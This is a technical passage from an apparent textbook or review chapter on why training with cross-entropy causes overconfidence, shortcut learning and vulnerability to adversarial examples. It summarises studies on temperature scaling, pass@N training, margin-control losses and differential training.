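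Even after this correction, D has a higher loss than C. D is equally confident about its right and wrong answers, whereas C is less confident when it is wrong. A single temperature cannot create that difference in confidence, which a user needs in order to send doubtful cases to an expert.

### Recent image models

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were systematically overconfident, more so than earlier, shallower ones, and that temperature scaling was an effective remedy. Newer designs do not fit this pattern, though many later papers repeat it as a fact about neural networks in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 per cent of the images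 with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining on larger collections, altered training images and regularisation (measures against overfitting) as possible causes of the underconfidence in these models, but do not isolate which is responsible. Some of these stop the loss from rewarding ever-larger logits. Label smoothing, for instance, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, which gives the loss a minimum at finite logits. The underconfidence therefore does not contradict the argument from the slope, which assumes one-hot labels and long training on examples that the model already gets right.

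Classifiers of medical images can also be underconfident. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) fitted temperatures for three networks that classify cervical cells. For two of them the best T was about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed, so the true optimum may be lower. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites a cervical cell study in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85 to 95 per cent without affecting how well the models distinguished the classes.

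These corrections rely on new images resembling the held-out ones. When images change, confidence usually rises relative to accuracy. This made the older models in the ImageNet study more overconfident, but it partly cancelled the underconfidence of the newer ones. On a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. Temperature scaling can make calibration on changed images worse by removing the underconfidence that would have offset the rise in confidence. On the most severely corrupted images, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, a temperature fitted on clear images did not improve calibration on heavily clouded ones. One model had an ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

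Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes to the images, such as new scanners, places or tissue stains. After recalibration, no training loss designed for calibration consistently beat cross-entropy. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration on the changed images but often worsened it on images of the original kind. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated throughout, and after a further test they attributed the gain to the pretraining rather than the models' size.

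Averaging the outputs of several models helped too. For such ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend leaving out the unrelated pictures and scaling each member before averaging. Although scaling never changes a single model's decisions, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* points out that scaling the members separately can change the ensemble's decisions.

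The labels set another limit. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard recalibration methods assume one correct label per example. If six of ten pathologists call a slide abnormal and the data set records only the majority vote, a perfectly calibrated prediction of the recorded label would give "abnormal" a probability near 1, even though four of the pathologists disagreed.

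### Many attempts at one problem

Overconfidence matters more when a system can try several times. A language model is a classifier that repeatedly chooses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The cross-entropy of a whole answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If a program can check answers, as it can for formal proofs and much computer code, a user can sample N answers and keep any that pass. The relevant measure is then pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct.

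In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to state the answers to math problems without any reasoning. They trained it with ordinary cross-entropy for four epochs, or passes through the data, on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, then tested it on 500 others.

| Epochs | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
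|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Longer training steadily raised the success rate with a single attempt and lowered it with 256 attempts or more. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, behaved the same way. The model's confidence in its most likely answers grew with each epoch, but only a small share of its highly confident answers were correct. When such an answer is wrong, repeated sampling mostly reproduces the same mistake. Easy problems contributed to the effect, since late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest level already reduced success with 256 attempts.

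On a single problem with probability p for the correct answer, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so any rise in p raises pass@N at every N. The conflict arises across problems. Chen and colleagues compare a model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other with a model that has a 10 per cent chance per attempt on each. The first model's average pass@N is 50 per cent at every N, while the second model's exceeds that at seven attempts and reaches 81 per cent at sixteen.

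Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as the same as maximising success on one attempt, but the two differ across several problems. In their example, the certain model gives one correct answer a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy is infinite, while the hedging model's is 2.30. Cross-entropy on new problems would therefore be lower for the model that does better with many attempts. This suggests that much of the damage came from minimising the loss for too long on the training answers, where certainty is not penalised.

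Some mismatch would remain even if the model gave the true probabilities. Suppose one of two answers is correct with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. To maximise the chance of success in N attempts, a model should sample the likelier answer with probability q, where q/(1 − q) = 4^(1/(N−1)). For two attempts q is 0.8, the same as the true probability, but for eleven it is 0.53. Over eleven attempts, sampling with this q succeeds 99.96 per cent of the time, sampling with the true probabilities succeeds 98.3 per cent of the time, and always giving the likelier answer succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. In this small case, overconfidence reduces success far more than the remaining mismatch in the objective does.

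The modified loss of Chen and colleagues is minus the logarithm of pass@N for the training answer:

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For N = 1 the factor is always 1. For N = 256 it is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and less than one ten-billionth at p = 0.1. Training therefore does almost nothing to further raise the probability of an answer that 256 attempts would find anyway.

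Training worked best when N was close to the number of attempts used. The gains were smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five epochs, the model trained with the modified loss solved 64.3 per cent of problems within 64 attempts, against 60.9 per cent with cross-entropy, but on a single attempt it solved 7.8 per cent, against 9.9 per cent with cross-entropy. On MiniF2F, a set of formal theorems, applying the loss to whole proofs raised success from 37.4 to 38.7 per cent. Five models trained with different settings of a step-by-step version of the loss together reached 43.6 per cent, while one cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts reached 39.5 per cent. Part of that gain may come from combining models, since there was no comparison with a group of cross-entropy models.

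In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) generalise the method to other ways of using several answers. They multiply the cross-entropy gradient by (p/p̃) × ∂p̃/∂p, where p̃ is the probability that the whole procedure returns the correct answer. For pass@N, this factor is exactly F. For a majority vote, they approximate p̃ by the chance that the correct answer receives at least k of N votes, so training concentrates on problems where the vote is close. They also derive factors for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, and apply the method to models of proteins.

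Training Mistral-7B, another small language model, for 64 attempts raised its success rate within 64 attempts on the MATH problems from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent, but lowered its success rate on one attempt from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. The evidence for majority voting is weaker. Training for 16 votes raised accuracy with 16 votes from 23.6 to 25.9 per cent, but each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, nearly as large as the gain.

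## Why training can prefer a shortcut to the feature that defines the class

A classifier can fit its training data using shortcuts that later cause errors. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. A stable feature, such as the animal's shape, still predicts the label when the classifier is in use.

Some shortcuts are informative: they improve predictions on the training distribution even for a model that already uses the stable features, so it is easy to see why training picks them up. Others are redundant because a stable feature already determines the label, and it is much harder to see why training would pick those up.

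### Informative shortcuts

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not contain. The best predictor on such training data has to use the ink. But the classifier is meant to help doctors make that judgement, so the marks will usually be missing when it is used.

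Suppose two classes are equally common. A stable feature matches the label 80 per cent of the time, a shortcut matches it 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The lowest possible expected cross-entropy is 0.500 with the stable feature alone and 0.252 with both. When the two features conflict, the odds favour the shortcut by 9 to 4, so the Bayes classifier always follows the shortcut and is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. If the shortcut later matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, the same classifier is wrong on 90 per cent of inputs, while a classifier using only the stable feature would still be wrong on 20 per cent.

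Any consistent loss leads to the same decisions, so the problem is not specific to cross-entropy. The developer needs other data or outside knowledge about which feature the model should use. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) notes that when the stable features are noisy, even the optimal model needs the shortcut to reach its best accuracy, so deleting the shortcut lowers accuracy.

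### A redundant shortcut

In many tasks that people solve by looking, the input settles the label. A photograph of a person with visible hair shows whether the hair is blond, and the person's gender adds nothing. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ask why classifiers still use the shortcut in such tasks. They study artificial data with three ingredients:

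- the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability;
- the shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise;
- the input is x = (Bz, y, δ), where δ is a list of d − 2 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution.

The second entry of the input is the label itself, so a linear rule that uses only this entry is always correct. The factor B makes the shortcut larger than the stable feature. In the main experiment, B is 10 and the input has d = 300 dimensions. The shortcut matches the label in 90 per cent of the 1,000 training examples and 10 per cent of the 1,000 test examples.

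Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on cross-entropy for 50,000 epochs. It classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth, yet its test accuracy stayed below 40 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and a model that relied on the stable feature would have scored 100 per cent.

The model fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was about 90 per cent on examples whose shortcut matches the label (the shortcut group) and about 30 per cent on the rest (the leftover group). In training, it had used the shortcut for the roughly 900 examples in the shortcut group and memorised the other 100 using the random numbers in δ.

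Training can favor the shortcut partly because the model learns it faster. When all weights are zero, the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the average of y times the corresponding input. That average is 10 × 0.8 = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the stable feature, so the shortcut's weight at first grows eight times as fast. The shortcut's input values are also ten times as large, so its contribution to the score grows 80 times as fast. This explains why the model uses the shortcut first, but not why it fails to switch to the stable feature later.

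### Why the maximum-margin rule can use the shortcut

Puli and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours the shortcut because it is biased towards the maximum-margin separator. This is the weight vector with the smallest squared length (the sum of its squared weights) among those that give every training example a score margin of at least 1.

The stable feature alone needs a weight of 1, which has a squared length of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 1/B to give the shortcut group a margin of 1, and the squared length of that weight is 1/B², or 0.01 when B is 10. The same weight gives the leftover group a margin of −1, so each of those examples needs another 2 from elsewhere to reach a margin of 1.

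The noise can supply the margin that the leftover examples need. Let k be the number of leftover examples, multiply each one's noise vector by its label, and add up the results. If the noise weights are 2/d times this sum, each leftover example gains a margin of about 2, because the squared length of its own noise vector is about d. Examples in the shortcut group are not part of the sum, so their margins change only by chance, typically by 2√(k/d). The squared length of the noise weights is about 4k/d.

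With 10,000 examples, ten of them leftover, and 1,000 noise features, the shortcut and the noise together have a squared length of about 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Correcting for chance overlaps between noise vectors raises the total, but it stays well below 1. The maximum-margin separator therefore relies more on the shortcut and memorised noise than on the feature that defines the class.

Puli and colleagues' theorem makes the argument precise. It states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ for which the maximum-margin separator depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), whenever

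- the number of training examples n exceeds N₀;
- the leftover group has fewer than n/10 members;
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), so the noise has many dimensions for each leftover example;
- B > C₂ √(d/k), so the shortcut is large.

"Depends more" means that B times the shortcut's weight exceeds the stable feature's weight. The average margin of a new leftover example is then negative, and its noise is equally likely to raise or lower that margin, so accuracy in that group is at most 50 per cent. A smaller dependence doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In a run with 200 dimensions, the model gave the shortcut some weight and still classified every test example correctly.

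The theorem does not cover the main experiment. The constants in its proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 examples and 100 leftovers it requires more than four billion dimensions. A corollary allows fewer dimensions than examples, but with this C₁ it requires over 100 million examples to allow even one leftover. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for tight constants, and the effect surely begins much earlier. However, for the main experiment, the rough calculation above gives a squared length of 1.35 for shortcut plus noise, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone.

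The maximum-margin separator in that experiment may therefore rely mainly on the stable feature. The direction of the weights approaches its limit only as 1/log t, so it can still be far from that limit after 50,000 epochs. The poor test accuracy may be due as much to slow training as to the solution it approaches. A run with 800 dimensions fits the theorem's argument better, because the same calculation gives 0.51. With a very weak penalty on squared weights, that model reached a test accuracy of about 50 per cent, and heavier penalties lowered it.

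The argument applies to any loss that falls exponentially at large margins, not just cross-entropy. The problem can also occur in nonlinear models. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions each still had a test accuracy below 50 per cent after 40,000 epochs, although its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰.

### Memorisation and delay

Noise matters in this account because it lets the model memorise the examples that the shortcut cannot fit. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compared training on similar data with and without noise specific to each example. Without the noise, the model learned the shortcut first but then had to learn the stable feature to fit the exceptions, and it generalised well. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions, so it no longer needed the stable feature to fit them.

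The earlier study *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposed a related hypothesis for data in which the stable feature is noisy. In models large enough to fit every training example, training seems to favour the solution that memorises the fewest examples. That solution uses the shortcut if the shortcut has fewer exceptions than the stable feature.

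A network can also keep relying on a shortcut when it has no fixed training set to memorise. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network trained on fresh examples at every step. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is a shortcut that differs from the label in a fraction λ of cases.

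They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples with a large margin, the gradients from those examples shrink and it learns the true rule more slowly. After as much training as it would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100 per cent where the shortcut works and close to zero where it does not. The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but keeps the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports delayed learning and retained shortcuts.

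A redundant shortcut mainly delays learning of the feature that defines the class if training keeps including examples where the shortcut fails, unless the network can memorise those examples. A large network can usually memorise them when the training set is fixed.

### Losses that push margins towards one value

A rule that uses only the stable feature gives every example in the artificial data the same margin, while using the shortcut raises margins in one group and lowers them in the other. Puli and colleagues prove that with more examples than dimensions, the only linear rule with equal positive margins on all training examples is the one that uses the stable feature alone. Any other rule could equalize the margins only if the noise exactly cancelled the shortcut's effect on every example, which has probability zero.

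They therefore propose margin-control losses, which fall until the margin reaches a chosen value and then rise again. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score to cross-entropy. For two classes and a score margin m it is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²

With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. If the shortcut already gives an example a larger margin than that, the example pushes the shortcut's weight down, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would keep pushing it up. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this loss in 2021 as spectral decoupling, with a different justification.

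Puli and colleagues tested it and three other margin-control losses on three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and gender is the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by a label and a shortcut value, such as blond men. Just Train Twice is an older method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

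| Method | Group labels used for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Cross-entropy | no | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

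Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the cross-entropy result of 72.8 per cent has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Still, all four margin-control losses beat cross-entropy on every collection, with and without group labels. They were also less sensitive to tuning. On CelebA, cross-entropy exceeded 60 per cent with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training), while each margin-control loss exceeded 70 per cent with all eight.

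The theorem about equal margins does not explain these results. The networks had far more parameters than examples, so they could give all training examples equal margins in many ways, including by combining a shortcut with memorised exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is not unique in such models and rely on the experiments instead.

Equal margins are also the wrong target when some labels are more certain than others. If 60 per cent of one kind of email is spam, the correct score for it is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, while unmistakable spam should score much higher. A loss that pulls both towards the same margin removes a difference that users need. When a shortcut is informative, the true probabilities depend on whether the features agree, so equal margins would be wrong for the training distribution. Label errors also cause a problem, because a model has to memorise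 a mislabelled example to give it the same margin as the rest.

Margin control improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA even though the data departed from some of these assumptions. Puli and colleagues inspected images that a margin-control model had misclassified and found many with wrong labels, such as blond people labelled as not blond. In all three collections, one class also has over 75 per cent of the examples. A single target margin could favour that class, so Puli and colleagues set a separate target for each class.

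Even when the stable feature predicts the class perfectly, the loss affects the predicted probabilities. A margin of 1.18 corresponds to a probability of 0.76, which is underconfident if the true probability is 1. Temperature scaling can correct this if the margins are equal.

For each training example, Bayat and colleagues instead take the class probabilities predicted by a model that did not train on it, calibrate them, and add their logarithms to the logits inside cross-entropy. Examples that the other model already gets right, perhaps through a shortcut, then contribute little to the gradient, while exceptions to that shortcut contribute more. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 54.3 to 89.9 per cent on CelebA, but only from 67.2 to 68.1 per cent on CivilComments.

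Developers who know the groups can also use Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data balanced across groups. *SAGE* (2026) lists it at 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds. But comparisons across papers are unreliable. *SAGE* gives 88.5 per cent for Correct-n-Contrast, another two-stage method, while Puli and colleagues measured 68.0 per cent for it on the same dataset. They attribute its higher published result to unusual weight-decay settings chosen to make the first model rely on the shortcut.

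### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When a shortcut is redundant, ordinary held-out data can in principle reveal that a model relies on it. In the artificial experiment, a model with accuracies of 90 and 30 per cent in the two groups would classify about 84 per cent of new examples from the training distribution correctly, well below the 100 per cent achievable with the stable feature. But if only one example in 1,000 conflicts with the shortcut, the accuracies of the shortcut and the stable feature can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

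D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those scores give no reason to choose one classifier over another, even though the classifiers may behave very differently on other data. To demonstrate this, they trained 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

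This spread among identically trained models is evidence that the training distribution is not the only cause. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if every good predictor on the data had to use the same shortcut, these models should all show the same defect.

They found a clearer case of shortcuts that vary between training runs in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained five copies, fine-tuned each 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and checked whether the ratings linked occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On the ordinary test, agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

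Medical classifiers showed a similar problem. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

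Pretraining on much larger datasets raises accuracy without removing the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 30 fine-tuned copies of a network pretrained on 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2 per cent accuracy, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

A classifier does not always learn the shortcuts in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a test for whether it has learned one. A language model proposes surface patterns in the training text, and a statistical check keeps those associated with a label. Another language model then edits sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

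They applied the test to BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, after training both to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT used nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six, ignoring the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. On a sentiment task, neither the data's correlations nor the test led to any confirmed shortcut, and correcting for the unused patterns did not help.

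For the confirmed shortcuts, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer on balanced groups. This improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set built to detect such shortcuts. On CivilComments, the automatically found groups gave the same worst-group accuracy as hand-labelled ones, 70.1 per cent. Puli and colleagues obtained about the same result by changing the loss.

Much larger models that answer questions about images also take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved answers on patterns not included in the fine-tuning, but lowered overall performance. This fix changed the training data, so it doesn't show whether a different loss would help models of this size.

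## Small input changes that flip the prediction

Classifiers can also fail on inputs that look the same as ones they get right. Someone who knows a network's weights can often turn a correct decision into a wrong one by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input constructed so that the classifier's decision is wrong by human judgement. Such changes exist wherever the robustness margin is small.

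### The slope of the loss with respect to the input

The calculation that gives the slope of the loss for each weight can also give its slope for each entry of the input x:

∂L/∂x = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∂zⱼ/∂x

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed inputs, whereas an attacker changes the input to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

For a linear classifier with two classes, let s = w·x + b be the score in favour of the correct class and p the predicted probability of that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w. If an attacker may change each entry of the input by at most ε, the most harmful change lowers every entry with a positive weight by ε and raises every entry with a negative weight by ε. This reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

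Suppose the input has 10,000 entries, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 2, so the correct class has a probability of 0.88. Moving every entry by 0.04 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 4, to −2, and the probability falls to 0.12. A change of 0.02 is enough to bring the score to zero. If the entries are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, a change of 0.04 is about ten of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

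Random noise of the same size, which moves each entry up or down by 0.04, typically shifts the score by only 0.04 because most of the effects cancel. This is a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. A classifier that is accurate on noisy photographs may therefore still have a very small robustness margin.

The number of entries matters too. With 100 entries and weights of size 0.1, the weight vector still has Euclidean length 1, but a change of 0.04 in every entry shifts the score by only 0.4. The Euclidean robustness margin is 2 in both cases, but the margin measured by the largest change to any one entry is 0.2 with 100 entries and 0.02 with 10,000.

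High confidence does not protect the classifier. As the probability p rises, the factor 1 − p shrinks the slope but does not change its direction, and the attack above uses only the direction. If the computer rounds p to exactly 1, the slope becomes zero and the attack fails because it has no direction to follow. The rounding does not increase the robustness margin, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

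In a deep network, the slope of the loss changes as the input moves. Attackers therefore take many small steps, and whenever a step goes beyond the allowed distance from the original input, they return to the nearest allowed point. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Early explanations

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep classifier predict the wrong class, and found changes that people could hardly see. A second network trained on different examples often misclassified the same altered images. Researchers at first suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks caused these errors.

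Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They attacked networks with a single step along the sign of the slope, as in the linear example, and this was often enough to flip the prediction. In their view, networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so many small changes add up. This view explains how an attack works on a trained network, but not why training gives weight to thousands of entries that each matter so little.

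### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that those small weights reflect real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any number f computed from the input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y × f is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.

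The linear example fits this definition. Suppose there is no offset and each of the 10,000 entries averages 0.02 in the direction of the correct class. With weights of size 0.01, the entries produce an average score of 2. Changing each entry by 0.04 against the correct class turns its average from 0.02 into −0.02, so every entry is useful but non-robust.

A non-robust feature is not necessarily a shortcut, because it can still predict the label on new photographs from new cameras and fail only when someone deliberately alters the image. A classifier that ignored such features could make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so training with any consistent loss may favour classifiers that use them.

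To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each training image, chose a new class for it, and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then used the new class as the label, so a slightly altered photo of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

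They chose the new class either at random or by always moving to the next class in a fixed order. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
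| Altered images, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The second relabelling is the stricter test because images that visibly show a dog always get the label of the next class. A network that learned from what people see would therefore get nearly every test image wrong. The 43.7 per cent score means the slight changes contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class.

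Another experiment used a network trained for robustness to produce images that lacked most non-robust features. A classifier trained on those images with a standard loss and training method was somewhat robust, so in this case the change in the data made the difference.

The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Gabriel Goh showed that some of the accuracy with random new classes could come from faint traces of robust features in the altered images. This objection is weaker for the fixed order, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Eric Wallace trained networks on another model's mistakes without any adversarial changes and still obtained useful accuracy, which suggests that the relabelling experiment partly transfers what one model has learned to another.

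Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on these examples, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions, learned almost nothing about ordinary images. Some adversarial examples can therefore result from defects in one network rather than from useful features. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that their thesis requires only that useful non-robust features cause some of the adversarial examples found in practice.

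### An off-centre data set

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability to small input changes comes from the data, while a paper from the same year suggests that it comes from the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that certain support vector machines, older classifiers that compute a maximum-margin separator directly, resist small changes much better than neural networks. They attributed this to the machines' stronger nonlinearity. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) object that the two kinds of classifier are also trained differently, and they suspect that the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent makes neural networks more vulnerable.

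Two training examples, a positive one at (21, 1) and a negative one at (19, 1), are enough to show the mechanism. The best boundary is the line x₁ = 20, which is at a distance of 1 from both, but gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches a different line.

Without an offset, the limit would be the maximum-margin separator. With an offset b, gradient descent treats b as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. The offset then counts towards the length of the weight vector, and the limit minimises w₁² + w₂² + b² subject to

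21w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 19w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that w₁ must be at least 1. With w₁ = 1, the sum w₂ + b must equal −20. The best line has w₂ = 0 and offset b = −20, for a total of 401. Splitting the −20 equally, with w₂ = b = −10, reduces the total to 201. The limit is therefore the line x₁ − 10x₂ − 10 = 0, which is 1/√101, or about 0.10, from each example.

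The second coordinate is 1 for both examples, so it carries no information about the class. Yet raising it from 1 to slightly more than 1.1 flips the decision on the positive example. Training gave it a large weight because a constant input multiplied by its weight adds a constant to the score, which can serve as part of the offset.

Centring the data restores the best margin. Subtracting the average of the two examples, (20, 1), moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Separating them no longer requires an offset, and the limit has w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a margin of 1.

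Nar and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose all training examples share the same value Δₖ in each of several perpendicular directions. Write γ for the best possible margin and B for the offset, with the weights scaled so that the smallest difference in score between a positive and a negative example is 2. The margin in the limit is then at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ²)

In the example, γ is 1, B is −10 and the only Δ is 1, which gives 1/√101 again. They conclude that the danger grows as the data occupy fewer of the available dimensions, because the sum then has more terms. However, B can shrink at the same time. If the two examples had 99 constant coordinates equal to 1, rather than a single one, B would shrink to −0.2 and the margin would be 0.45. A single constant coordinate of 1 is the worst case for these two examples.

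Changing the loss is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix this example. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights and with targets of 1 and −1, also finds the shortest solution that fits both points, which is again w = (1, −10) and b = −10.

| Loss | Data | Margin in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | as given | 0.10 |
| Squared error | as given | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | centred | 1 |
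| Cross-entropy on the difference between the two examples | as given | 1 |

The last row is the remedy that Nar and colleagues propose, differential training. For every pair of a positive example x and a negative example y, they minimise

log(1 + exp(−w·(x − y)))

The difference here is (2, 0), so anything the two examples share cancels and w₂ stays at zero. They then set the offset separately, halfway between the closest scores of the two classes. They prove that for any linearly separable data, the weights converge in direction to those of the maximum-margin separator. The loss is still logistic loss, applied to the difference between two examples instead of to a single example. In the linear case, the problem therefore comes from how gradient descent handles the offset when the data is far from the origin.

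### From two points to a network

Nar and colleagues extend the argument to networks by treating the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the data for a final linear classifier. They trained a four-layer network to tell aeroplanes from horses in CIFAR-10 and found that these outputs, 84 numbers per image, lay in only two dimensions. With other versions of gradient descent, 20 dimensions captured almost all the variation.

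A low number of dimensions reduces the margin only if the outputs also share a nonzero value in some direction, as they do in the second coordinate of the example. Counting dimensions does not show whether they do. In a direction where every image has the value zero, Δ is zero and adds nothing to the bound. Even a poor margin in the last layer would not determine the margin in the input, because the earlier layers can stretch or shrink distances.

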